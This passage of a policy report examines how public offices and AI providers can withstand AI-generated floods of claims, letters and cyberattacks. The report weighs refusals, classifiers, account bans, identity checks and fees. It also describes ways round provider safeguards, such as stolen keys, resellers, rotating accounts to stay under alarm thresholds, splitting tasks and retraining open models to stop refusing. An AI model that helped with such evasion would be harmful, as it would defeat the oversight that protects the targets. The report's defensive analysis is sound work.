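| 4. Effort of submitting | Legal writing used to put people off | Raises |
| 5. Expected benefit | A win may bring months of payments | Raises |
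| 6–9. Efficiency and flexibility of the service | A judge must study each case, but Duisburg coped with a surge | Mixed |
| 10. Rigid budgets and entitlement rules | The court can't change who qualifies | Raises |
| 11. Work that the law requires | Judges must examine every submission | Raises |
| 12. Budgets that assume low take-up | Varies from one benefit to another | Unclear |
| 13. Cost of a successful request | A full court case, then perhaps payments | Raises |

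Factors 6 to 9 together describe how well a service could absorb a surge. Standard data formats help because they let software process simple cases without an official. A digital identity system also helps, because it saves staff from checking who each applicant is. Neither helps a social court much, since the hard part of its work is judging disputes.

An annual tax return differs from a records request on the fourth factor, because each person can file only one return a year and no similar limit applies to records requests. Filing a return also takes a lot of effort, so agents could bring in many people who never bothered to claim a small refund, but the annual limit restricts how far the number of returns can rise.

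The matrix has no formula for combining the factors, and nobody has yet tested whether they predict which services get into trouble. Some factors also overlap. A claim worth a lot of money raises both the expected benefit to the claimant and the cost of a successful request, so counting the rows marked "raises" would count it twice. An office can still fill in most of the matrix without forecasting AI progress, because only the first two factors depend mainly on the technology.

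## Stopping misuse at the AI provider and the target

A court can't turn away a flood of claims, but an AI provider, the company that runs a model and sells access to it, can sometimes stop one before it arrives. The provider handles every request its customers make, so it may also be able to stop an attack or a false letter campaign that is still in preparation. The organisations that attackers target can't see these preparations, but they control their own passwords, websites and stored data, and protecting these helps whichever model the attacker uses.

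### What each control sees

The earliest control is the model's refusal. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, but it can judge a request only from the conversation so far. The Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, which might have sent the security forces after them. According to Anthropic, Claude refused, so the operator used claims from anonymous sources instead. The refusal may have protected those people, but the operation continued.

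Refusals also fail to stop anyone who can do the work without the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports pointed to a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI probably achieved more by noticing those reports than by refusing to write the plan.

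A classifier is a separate program that scores requests for signs of misuse, before or after the model answers. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic now uses automatic checks on its most capable models to block individual requests for things like ransomware or mass data theft.

Because malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and the classifier flags 99% of malicious requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 100 million requests, it would flag 990 of the 1,000 malicious ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

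Investigators therefore need to look at the whole account. At that error rate, an innocent user who makes 1,000 requests triggers about one false alarm, so an account with twenty alarms stands out. If investigators find misuse, the provider can ban the account. A ban relies on a record of past behaviour, so it usually comes after the model has given some help.

The sooner a ban comes, the more it hurts the attacker. The thief from the earlier example pays $5 an attempt and succeeds once in a hundred, so a victim has to be worth more than $500. Suppose each new account costs him $50. If an account lasts for 100 attempts, bans add 50 cents to each attempt and raise the threshold to $550. If it lasts for only five, they add $10 to each attempt and raise the threshold to $1,500.

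A hospital's security team and a thief may send a model the same request to find weaknesses in the hospital's network. Under verified access, the provider checks who the customer is before the work starts. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic now sends riskier requests of this kind through a Cyber Verification Program, so that defenders can keep using its models. Such a check would have made it harder for the Chinese state-sponsored group of 2025 to pass as a security firm, but it would not help if someone stole a verified customer's login.

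A provider can also delay the release of its strongest models while it studies what they can do and prepares safeguards. Criminals want early access to these models. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says all of these attempts failed, although the group stole working keys for released models from another company.

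Finally, providers send governments and other companies indicators, which are traces such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, so that the recipients can search their own records for them. Providers also receive tips. Anthropic began investigating the Central African operation after hearing from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. In another case, criminals had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool and planned to exploit it on a large scale. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from Google's threat intelligence group, reports that Google worked with the tool's maker to deal with the flaw and may have prevented the attack. Google doesn't believe the criminals used its own model, so account monitoring alone would not have revealed the plan.

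Sharing works less well when the recipients have no common name for what they are looking for. Guru and colleagues point out that the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack in sequence, as the 2025 espionage group's agent did.

### Losing sight of a campaign

An AI provider and a social media company see different stages of an influence operation. The provider may see the plan, the target list, the invented journalists and the first drafts. Anthropic says this often lets it act before an operation starts, but it can't see what happens once the operation is live. To find out, it relies on public reporting, other companies' data and its own searches of the open internet.

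OpenAI's experience shows that a provider can tell little from drafts about the effect they will have. In one operation linked to Russia, some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the accounts that published them mattered more than the use of AI. In May 2026 Google likewise reported that AI had brought no breakthrough for influence operations, and it had not found the material its own model generated for them in circulation. The three companies broadly agree, though all of them mainly see how operations are prepared.

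A letter campaign against a regulator is harder to track, because no social media company stands between the sender and the inbox. The AI provider may see someone draft 10,000 letters but not know whether he sent them to the regulator, which can't tell who drafted the letters it receives. An indicator shared between the two could be very useful, but the sharing that providers describe is mostly with other companies and government security agencies.

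### Ways round the provider

Many attackers use somebody else's account. Customers accidentally leave access keys in apps, websites and public code, and criminals collect these keys to use or sell. A stolen key provides free computing and hides the thief, because the provider's records show the customer's name. In the ShinyHunters cases, attackers used one such key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Blocking the key would also have cut off the customer's own service, so a provider has some reason to check carefully before acting.

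Illicit resellers make users harder to identify by pooling many accounts behind one service and selling access to it, so the provider sees the mixed requests of many buyers. Google found that some of these services combine accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that attackers also automatically open new accounts to replace those they lose. Google suggests that providers learn to recognise the resellers' servers. Buyers also take a risk. One group sold cheap access to "Claude" that connected customers to a different model, while its software stole their logins.

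Attackers can avoid standing out by rotating accounts. Twenty alarms are conspicuous in one account with 1,000 requests. If an attacker spreads the same requests evenly over twenty accounts, each has 50 requests and one alarm. About one in twenty innocent accounts of that size also has one alarm. The attacker can also divide the work into tasks that look harmless separately, or give different tasks to different providers. OpenAI has seen attackers use several companies' models at different stages, in which case no company sees the whole operation.

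An open-weight model on a private machine has no provider to supervise it. The user has no account to ban and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded. The Israeli news site ynet reports that a Chinese espionage group ran open models on its victims' own cloud computers. The victims paid for the computing, and no AI company could monitor the requests.

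Still, the trouble criminals take to steal commercial access suggests that free models don't serve them equally well. Part of the attraction is free computing, since running a large model yourself is expensive. Google calls the cost of premium models and computing one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Provider controls help keep that barrier in place, but they will matter less as open models improve.

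Speed is a further problem. In the same September report, Google described a criminal who planned, built and ran a campaign in under six hours and stole thousands of logins. A ban the next day would have come too late, so a provider needs controls on each request to stop attacks like this. At the time, Google had not seen any fully autonomous attack pipelines in real use, which fits Anthropic's cases, where people still chose the targets. By 16 November, however, Google had published an article headed *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026).

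### Tracing an agent to a person

Someone harmed by an agent may have nobody to complain to. The operator of the agent that defamed Scott Shambaugh apologized to him but never gave a name.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared technical systems outside the agents. An agent would carry an identifier that websites and other agents could read, and a record would link the identifier to a person or company. The website wouldn't need to learn who that is, since a provider could keep the name and release it only to a court. The identifier has to be hard to copy, or one person's agent could pose as another's. A common format would help because a council can't support a different system for every product. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on standards for AI agents, which includes work on their identity.

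Knowing who runs an agent achieves little unless that person is responsible for what it does. Under operator liability, the operator would have to pay for the damage, perhaps even if he never ordered it. Suppose an unsupervised agent causes an average of $500 of damage to strangers, and supervising it would cost $50. Liability gives the operator a good reason to spend the $50, which he would otherwise save. It is most useful against carelessness, since theft and fraud are already crimes. It is much less useful if the operator has no money or lives abroad, and a strict version could discourage volunteers from running harmless agents.

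These measures first burden honest users, who have to register and give up some privacy. A thief can leave the identifier off, run an open model or use another person's name. Anthropic describes one criminal who automated account creation and got the accounts through identity checks. A list of who runs which agent would also be valuable to a government that spies on its critics, so it matters a great deal who keeps the list.

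Identifiers can still help a website by shrinking the group of agents it has to check closely. Suppose a million honest agents and 10,000 malicious ones visit a website, so about 1% are malicious. If 95% of the honest agents and none of the malicious ones carry identifiers, 60,000 agents lack them, and one in six of those is malicious. The website can check those closely and leave the others alone. But if only half of the honest agents carry identifiers, only about 2% of the agents without them are malicious, so lacking an identifier is very weak evidence that an agent is malicious.

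Most of the benefit therefore comes only once nearly everyone has joined. That is still some way off, since most agents do not yet disclose that they are AI. Liability could help sooner by giving careful operators a reason to keep records of what their agents did. Neither measure addresses the separate problem of showing that a submission came from a human.

### Closing the easy ways in

The NCSC found that ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen. This makes sense because the attack programs look for systems that anyone can reach from the internet, try weak passwords and misuse connections that the owner forgot to protect. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* reports that the attackers did not even use known flaws that their victims had failed to patch. An agent can find such an opening in minutes, but it cannot use one that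 the owner has already closed.

The standard advice from the American agency CISA is for organisations to take systems off the internet where they can, install updates promptly and require a second proof of identity that a fake website can't capture. CISA also tells them to give each account only the access it needs and to divide up their networks, which limits the damage if someone gets in. According to Help Net Security, CISA says none of these measures is enough by itself.

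If three such defences each stop 80% of attempts independently, only 0.8% of attempts get past all three. A person who tries ten times has about an 8% chance of getting in, while an agent that tries 100 times has about a 55% chance. These chances are probably too high, because real attempts are not independent. For example, a password that failed once will fail again. Still, an attacker who can retry with little effort weakens any defence that works only most of the time.

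This is a good argument for what Florian Roth of Nextron Systems calls "defensive minimalism". He wants organisations to keep a feature, stored password or connection to a supplier only if there is a good reason for it, and would shut some services down completely. An agent gains nothing by retrying a service that no longer exists. Public offices can follow this advice only in part. A council can shut down a forgotten test server, but it has to keep the page where residents apply for permits.

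Defences that recognise known tools have become less reliable now that agents can rebuild those tools quickly. Some of the Russian-linked espionage group's programs also blocked security updates on the victim's computer, so that it would not receive new descriptions of the malware. Google found that attackers had probably used AI to disguise another program, which Google linked to Russian attacks on Ukraine. The program contained 32 pointless checks on daylight saving time, apparently to make it look harmless.

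Decoys can expose an attacker's program whatever it looks like. Defenders can plant a false password or file where no legitimate user would go, and treat any attempt to use it as an alarm. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the British centre recommends this partly because it wastes the agent's time. Ireland's cyber security centre expects current agents to run into such traps because they favour speed over stealth. More cautious agents might avoid some traps, but any agent that searches for passwords risks using a false one.

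"Ordinary" security is expensive, and not every organisation has it. Richard Horne of the NCSC says organisations have for decades "got away with doing tech on the cheap", according to ITPro. Some energy companies still depend on equipment that was not designed to go online. The NCSC's latest advice is to fix weaknesses within hours, not days, which is unrealistic for a small council with one technician. Governments can do part of the work centrally. The NCSC's free warning service told 8,500 organisations in the year to August 2026 that they might have suffered a break-in, and ministers have announced £70 million for a new centre to find weaknesses across the economy.

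The NCSC's finding also has limited predictive value, because attackers have had plenty of easy victims and little reason to try anything harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh says the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team, though he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Basic security will probably keep stopping cheap mass attacks, but it may not protect an organisation that a capable attacker singles out.

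### An amateur, a gang and a state

Nobody has measured how well each control works against each kind of attacker. The ratings below are judgements from the cases so far.

| Control | Lone amateur | Organised criminal | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Strong on commercial models | Moderate | Weak |
| Account bans | Moderate | Weak unless very fast | Weak |
| Verified access | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |
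| Delayed release | Strong for a time | Strong for a time | Moderate |
| Identifiers and liability | Useful against carelessness | Weak | Weak |
| Basic security | Strong | Strong against mass attacks | Partial |

An amateur depends most on the provider, because he needs the model's knowledge and may not know where else to go if it refuses. Free attack programs are reducing that dependence. Someone who downloads ARTEX and connects it to an open model avoids every control in the table except the last, but still needs a victim with weak security.

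Organised criminals can buy new accounts and stolen keys, so provider controls mostly raise their costs, which still matters because they work for profit. A gang that loses accounts every few hours and finds few weak passwords may give up on small firms and councils, even if it keeps targeting larger companies. Delayed release has worked well so far, considering how hard one group tried to get round it.

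A state can train or adapt its own models, and it doesn't need each attack to be profitable. Provider controls are therefore more useful for gathering intelligence on states than for stopping them. OpenAI could not stop the campaign against Japan's prime minister, but it learned a good deal about the organisation behind it from an official's requests for help with paperwork. A ministry should expect a determined state to get in sometimes, and should divide its network so that one stolen password does not expose everything.

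## Limiting who can submit, how often and at what cost

A public office cannot control AI providers, but it can set conditions for what it accepts. One of the simplest is a cap, such as five submissions per person per year. A cap hardly affects a resident who writes to the council twice a year, but it can stop a lobbyist from sending 10,000 letters only if the office knows which submissions come from the same person. On an ordinary web form, the lobbyist can enter a new name each time.

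### One sender, two thousand names

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many separate participants in a system that counts participants. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a paper about networks of computers that store copies of one another's files. Storing a file on five strangers' machines gives the expected protection only if each machine belongs to a different person.

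Douceur showed that, under realistic conditions, a computer on a large network can't establish whether different names belong to different participants without a trusted authority. Without one, it can only set a task that a single participant couldn't manage, such as solving many puzzles at once. But an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pass as a hundred participants. Unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, the attacker can also pass it under one name and take it again under another. Asking accepted participants to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough group of false participants can vouch for any number of others.

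Many public websites also use a puzzle to keep programs out. Regulations.gov, where most American federal agencies collect comments, uses one called reCAPTCHA, according to the Brennan Center. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, cites a program that passes every challenge in one version of reCAPTCHA with no more attempts than a person needs. By 2010 attackers could already pay people as little as $1 to solve a thousand such puzzles, so 10,000 submissions could have cost them about $10.

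A cap does more if each new identity is expensive. If an attacker wants to make *N* submissions, the cap is *k* and a false identity costs *p*, he has to spend

*Np*/*k*

If each identity is limited to five submissions and false identities cost $20 each, 10,000 submissions require 2,000 false identities and cost $40,000. Without the limit, they would cost almost nothing.

At $4 a comment, a prankster with $100 gets five identities and 25 submissions, too few to flood a consultation. The college student who sent about 7.7 million comments on net neutrality in 2017 would have needed $30.8 million. The broadband industry spent $4.2 million on the same consultation, which would have bought about a million false comments instead of 8.5 million. A company with a lot at stake could therefore still run a campaign, but it would have to be smaller.

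A state could easily afford $40,000, which is less than many governments pay one official for a year. It may not even need to buy identities if it can steal them. The Russian-linked espionage group described earlier took more than 300,000 national identity records from a single government authority. Attackers can also reuse false identities. If the 2,000 identities last for ten consultations, each campaign costs $4,000.

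A cap also gives little protection to an office that is already near capacity. The office in the earlier example needed only ten more requests a week to reach its limit. An attacker could send those 520 requests a year using 104 identities, at a total cost of $2,080.

The $20 price is an assumption, and real prices can be much lower. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduces an index of prices for fake account verifications on more than 500 websites. Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, reports prices as low as 8 cents. In the year to July 2025, the average price of verifying an account by text message was $4.93 in Japan, partly because of SIM card prices there, 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain. At those prices, 2,000 identities would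 cost $9,860, $520 and $200 respectively. A British council that counted people by their phone numbers would therefore add very little to an attacker's costs.

### What an identity check proves

Better checks rely on something that is hard to get twice. They differ in what the office learns from them and in whom they exclude.

| Check | What it proves | Who may be excluded | What people can steal or rent | Anonymous speech |
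|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government digital identity | Which legal person is submitting | People without documents or a suitable phone | Logins and unlocked phones | The office learns the name |
| Residency check | That the sender has an address in the area | Homeless people, recent arrivals, outside experts | Addresses and posted codes | Depends on whether the office keeps the address |
| Personhood credential | That the sender is a distinct human | Anyone the issuer can't or won't enrol | The credential, or the use of it | Mostly preserved |

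Government digital identity makes a cap easy to enforce, because software can count each person's submissions. Schmitz and colleagues recommend it for the services most exposed to flooding, and point out that it can also fill in details the state already has, which saves honest applicants work. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of it, though the quality varies widely. Each country in the European Union must offer residents a free digital wallet, an app that holds identity data checked by the state. An office that uses such a system should count submissions per claimant rather than per sender. Otherwise, under a limit of five, a law centre filing for 300 tenants would be blocked after the first five.

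According to *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), around 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online. Some are the refugees and poor people that benefits offices exist to serve. An office that requires a digital login therefore needs another way to apply, such as a counter with a clerk. An attacker would find it hard to send 2,000 people to that counter.

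A residency check suits a council that wants to know what local people think. Typing an address into a form doesn't prove that someone lives there, since some of the false letters to Californian air regulators carried the names of real people. Posting a code to the address is better, although a landlord with forty flats might be able to collect forty codes. *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026) describes a newer method, in which software could use an identity document on a resident's phone to confirm that they live in the right place for a government service, without handing over the document.

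Personhood credentials are a form of proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a distinct human, ideally without revealing which one. Adler and Hitzig's group requires that an issuer give each person only one credential, and that nobody be able to trace what the person does with it, even if the issuer and the websites compare records.

To get a credential, a resident might show an issuer her passport, which she could have obtained only by dealing with officials offline. When she comments on a proposed rule, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows she holds a valid credential she hasn't yet used in this consultation and reveals nothing else. If she tries again under another name, the proof fails. An AI system can write her comment, but it can't obtain a passport or break the cryptography.

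Porcelli proposes something similar using the European wallets. A resident would show her identity data to one issuer, which would sign a limited number of tokens without being able to recognise them later. She would use one token at each website, to show that a trusted issuer had vouched for a person. Anyone who reads a wallet directly must register with the authorities, but a website that only accepts these tokens would not have to. Porcelli acknowledges that the limit per person won't hold until the wallets restrict everyone to one pseudonym with the issuer.

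A single issuer could cut people off, so Adler and colleagues want several. This makes the cap looser. If an office accepts credentials from four issuers and allows five submissions for each, one person can make 20 submissions, which is still far fewer than 10,000.

### Credentials for sale

World, a company-backed project that Sam Altman co-founded, runs the best-known system of this kind. It scans people's irises to check that nobody enrols twice. More than 18 million people hold its proof, according to The Block's *World launches World ID suite for banks* (2026), barely up from about 17.9 million in April. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) gives the April figure and describes tests or planned uses at Zoom, DocuSign and Tinder. A council that required World's proof would turn away nearly everyone, since only about one person in 450 worldwide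 has it. Altman also runs OpenAI, where Adler and Hitzig worked when they wrote their proposal, though the proposal doesn't endorse any particular system.

Iris scans have their own problems. The Conversation points out that people whose data leak can't replace an iris the way they could a passport. World says it deletes the scans after converting them into a code. EPIC, an American privacy group, notes that the French regulator questioned the project's legality in July 2023 and that Kenya ordered it to stop collecting scans a month later.

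The more practical weakness is that people can sell their credentials. Gizmodo reported in 2023 that buyers in China were paying as little as $30 on a black market for the verification of people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. At that price, 2,000 identities would cost $60,000. Crypto News Navigator's *WLD Scams Are Spiking as Worldcoin Hits Twenty-Five Million Users* mentions accounts on sale for 50 cents in April 2026, which would cut the cost to $1,000, but the article is thin and I would not base a policy on its figure.

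Other schemes have had the same trouble. Idena checked that its members were human by having them all take a test at the same time, but Porcelli reports that members then rented out their accounts. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that such systems limit attackers only to the extent that people can't resell or share credentials, or use agents to produce them. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, an authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities, and checking for duplicates usually takes slow manual work.

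Privacy makes it harder to catch people who rent out their credentials. If nobody can link a credential's uses, one person can rent hers to fifty campaigns without anyone noticing. An office can ban the pseudonym it knows, but she can still rent out the credential for use elsewhere.

A credential also doesn't show that a human wrote the submission. World, for example, lets people pass their proofs to AI agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests tying every agent to one person, so that others can see when several agents have the same owner. That is enough for a cap, because the office only needs to count people.

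### Speaking without a name

Someone who claims a benefit has to give a name to get paid, so she loses little privacy through an identity check. A factory worker who wants to report her employer to a regulator, or a tenant who criticises the council that houses her, can lose much more. The US Supreme Court has called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent".

Personhood credentials protect such people better than a login with a legal name. But Adler and colleagues warn that people may stay silent if they merely believe somebody can trace them, and that officials may start to discount anyone who doesn't verify. A hostile government could also silence its critics by refusing them credentials.

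A consultation can avoid some of this by checking identity only when it counts how many people hold a view. If a comment points out an arithmetical error in a proposed rule, the error is there whoever sent the comment. An agency could read unverified comments for their arguments and leave them out of any total it publishes. This would protect it from false majorities, but it would still have to read every comment.

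### Charging money, time or computing

Friction is any money, time or effort that a person must spend to submit something. One advantage of a fee over a cap is that the office needn't know who is paying. At $4 each, 10,000 submissions cost $40,000 whether they are filed under one name or 10,000.

Courts in England and Wales charge £35 to bring a claim worth up to £300 and £10,000 for a claim worth more than £200,000. According to the National Law Review, these fees can be an effective filter. They are proportionally higher for small claims, at nearly 12% of a £300 claim but less than 5% of any claim above £200,000. Some claimants are exempt, which helps the poorest, though they have to find out about the exemption and apply for it.

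A refundable deposit should be gentler on honest people than a nonrefundable fee. Suppose an office takes $20 and keeps it only if it judges the submission abusive. If it keeps 2% of honest deposits and 90% of abusive ones, an honest sender loses 40 cents on average and an abusive one loses $18. But someone has to decide which submissions are abusive, and that may take as long as answering them. Some people also can't spare $20 for the weeks it takes to get a decision.

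Offices can ask people to appear in person, which an agent can't do. For this reason, the Brennan Center recommends more public hearings and town halls, at times and places that suit a broad range of people. An organiser can still pay people to attend, but if each wants $50, a crowd of 200 costs $10,000. The main drawback is that shift workers, carers and people who live far away may not be able to come, while a professional lobbyist nearly always can.

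In *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor proposed that, instead of paying a fee, the sender's computer do a moderately hard calculation before it can send a message. This works best against someone who sends millions of messages that are each worth next to nothing, but it is a poor fit for public offices. If each submission takes ten seconds of computing, 10,000 take about 28 hours, and at five cents an hour for a rented machine the attacker pays $1.40 in total. Raising the cost to $4 a submission would require an 80-hour calculation, which would take even longer on a resident's old phone.

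### When a burden keeps out the wrong people

Economists have a more general account of when such burdens are worth imposing. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) called a pure burden an ordeal and gave an example. One applicant would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another only 10. If the trouble of applying reduces wellbeing by 11 units, only the needier applicant applies, still gaining 89, and the office has separated the two without investigating either.

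The example works because the two applicants gain very different amounts. More generally, Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that a restriction has to burden impostors substantially more than the people the programme is for. Tedious forms often do the opposite. A healthy accountant can fill one in easily, while someone who is ill or reads poorly may give up on money she badly needs.

Agents disrupt the sorting even where it used to work. Suppose an agent removes nine-tenths of the trouble of applying. The burden falls from 11 units to 1.1, so the applicant who would gain only 10 is no longer deterred. To deter him again, the office would have to make the procedure ten times as hard, which means 110 units for anyone without an agent. A needy applicant without one would then stay away, because the benefit is worth only 100 to her.

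A field experiment in Indonesia suggests that these burdens are a blunt tool. *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting* found that making people apply for a cash benefit can lead them to sort themselves, but that adding to the burden did not necessarily sort them any better. The researchers estimated that waits would have to triple, to nine hours or more, before they could detect any further effect. The experiment predates AI agents, which a nine-hour wait in an online queue would not deter.

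### Restricting one person or closing the channel

A judge can order a vexatious litigant to get permission before filing again. This is fairer than a general fee because it affects only people with a record of abuse. Schmitz and colleagues point out that courts could handle such litigants case by case because they were rare, and that agents might make them much more common.

A judge has to read enough of the filings to justify such an order, and the litigant may then carry on through a relative or a company, which is a small-scale Sybil attack. These orders would also miss most of the recent growth in cases. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints drafted with AI came disproportionately from people filing for the first time, who have no record that would justify an order.

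The Brennan Center would also let agencies disregard records requests and comments if they can show that a bot sent them fraudulently. American state laws mostly don't allow this for records requests, even when the sender only wants to waste officials' time before an election. Requiring agencies to show fraud is important, because otherwise officials could ignore awkward requests by saying they looked automated.

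An office can close the channel altogether, at least for a while. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld did this in 2023. Schneier on Security reports that the magazine later reopened and says it can now separate human stories from AI-written ones well enough, though nobody knows how long that will last. A magazine that closes submissions loses some good stories, but if a benefits office closes its website, people may be unable to pay their rent, and if a court stops taking claims, they may have no remedy. Closing only the online form is milder, but it brings back the travel and queues that the form was supposed to end.

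### Why detecting AI text is a poor gate

Leaving the channel open and filtering out machine-written submissions can block legitimate ones too. Suppose an office receives 10,000 submissions, 1,000 of them from a machine campaign, and uses a detector that catches 90% of the campaign and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 900 campaign submissions and 450 others, so a third of the flagged submissions come from people who did nothing wrong. Another 100 campaign submissions get through. If only 100 of the 10,000 came from the campaign, about 85% of the flags would be wrong.

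Detectors have improved since July 2023, when OpenAI withdrew its own because it was not accurate enough. The commercial detector that Shah and Levy used on American court complaints flagged only one of 800 written before ChatGPT's release. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 11 of the 9,000 honest letters, a much more tolerable number. But a campaigner can test his letters against the same detector and rewrite them until they pass.

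Even a perfect detector of AI text would not show which letters are honest. If 3,000 of the 9,000 honest senders had used a chatbot to tidy up their letters, it would flag those letters along with the 1,000 from the campaign, and three-quarters of the flagged letters would express real people's opinions. That much chatbot use is plausible, since one British MP's caseworker says half the emails her office receives involve AI. The detector would also miss false letters that a company paid people to write by hand.

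Schneier on Security accepts AI help with writing but objects to lobbyists passing off their own letters as the opinions of many people. The National Law Review's legal advice similarly tells organisations that they usually can't know whether a complainant used AI, and that they have to handle the complaint the same way if he did. An AI detector may still help investigators decide where to look first, as long as nobody is denied a hearing because of it.

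### What governments have tried

Governments responded in 56% of the 84 cases of possible flooding that Schmitz and colleagues collected. Many responses were small, such as guidance on using AI. In 14 of the 84 cases (17%), governments added friction. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-generated requests, and opposition politicians called the plan undemocratic. In Japan, officials blocked some submissions to a consultation on energy policy by internet address.

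Blocking an IP address takes minutes, but the address identifies an internet connection that a whole university or block of flats may share. If one student's many submissions prompt a block, it could shut out everyone else in the building. An attacker can get around the block by renting other addresses. The Netherlands responded more precisely to firms that file property tax objections. A reform stopped the firms from collecting fees on certain requests, which removed their reason to file in bulk and left homeowners free to object for themselves.

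The case for friction is mostly practical. Officials can raise a fee or block an address in the middle of a surge, whereas rebuilding a service takes years. Governments have used such measures in earlier surges, and Schmitz and colleagues expect them to prevent most operational breakdowns. This expectation rests on precedent, because they did not measure how well the steps taken by the 14 governments worked.

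The argument against these barriers is that they fall hardest on people who are poor or bad with computers, and that they are sometimes illegal, as fees for welfare claims are in many countries. They can also fail to address long or complex requests. In 34 of the 84 cases, requests became longer or more complex without a clear rise in their number. A cap of five requests doesn't prevent a 200-page complaint, and someone who has paid £35 to file a claim may feel entitled to write at length. A page limit would address length more directly, but it would be easy for anyone with a chatbot to meet and harder for a person who has to cut down her own account of a complicated dispute.

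RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* objects that friction shuts out ordinary people who have finally managed to put their views into words, as well as organised bot campaigns. The group, which promotes new methods of democratic participation, wants governments to increase their capacity to listen instead. Its example is a Sydney go-kart track at risk of losing its lease. With some help from AI, the track's supporters sent the council 3,682 submissions, when the previous record for a development application was 800. The track's operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read the 345,000 words. Reading them at 200 words a minute would take about 29 hours, so most of the 45 days must be either time for other work or exaggeration.

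The objection is strong against fees, which would have put off many of the go-kart fans but hardly affected a property developer. It is weaker against a cap with a good identity check, which affects only people who submit repeatedly. RadicalxChange itself relies on checking where submissions come from, because its preferred software looks for agreement between different groups of people, and an attacker could invent the groups. But if the go-kart fans were all real, even a limit of one letter each would have left the council with thousands to read.

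## Handling what arrives

Reading the 3,682 letters about the go-kart track was only part of the Sydney council's work. Staff also have to sort such letters, merge the ones that say the same thing, work out what each asks for, make a decision and reply. At ten minutes a letter, the work takes more than 600 hours. An office can save time at every step, but with each shortcut it may miss something it needs to know.

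### Asking for less text

Much of the extra work comes from length, so an office can ask for less text. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, by the law firm CMS, suggests structured formats and reasonable word limits. A form for missed bin collections, for example, might ask only for the address, the date and what the resident wants done. If a ten-page letter takes 30 minutes to read and a form takes two, an office with 50 such complaints a week saves about 23 hours.

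Software can also check a form more easily than a letter. South Korea's civil courts now have a service that verifies case numbers, which presumably helps them catch citations of cases that don't exist. Schmitz and colleagues count this service among the redesigns that governments made in 13 of their 84 cases (15%). All of the redesigns were small.

Forms work badly for unusual cases. If a housing benefit form requires the landlord's name, a tenant whose landlord has died and whose heirs are fighting over the house has no correct answer. She may give up, or write something false that causes trouble later. A box marked "none of these fits" would help her, but a chatbot can fill that box with as much text as it allows. One compromise is to ask for a 300-word summary and let people attach whatever they like. Staff would open the attachments only when they can't decide from the summary.

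A short form is also easier to submit, so more people may use it, as happened when Boston introduced its app for municipal services. Forms therefore suit an office that receives very long letters better than one that receives too many letters.

### Merging the copies

When many people send the same letter, staff can read it once. Deduplication software usually finds copies by comparing their wording. It can cut each letter into overlapping runs of five words, then divide the number of runs that two letters share by the total number of distinct runs across the two. If each letter has 100 distinct runs and they share 80, the score is 80/120, or 67%. Ten thousand letters make nearly 50 million pairs, so a method called MinHash estimates the scores from a short digest of each letter. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) used MinHash to group 42.3 million comments that American agencies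 had received since 2016.

Merging similar letters can hide a distinct point. Suppose a woman copies a campaign's letter against electric water heaters and adds one sentence saying that her building's wiring can't carry the load. Her letter is 95% the same as the others, but the new sentence may be the only useful one in the pile. If staff check 50 letters at random from a group of 1,000, they have a 5% chance of finding hers.

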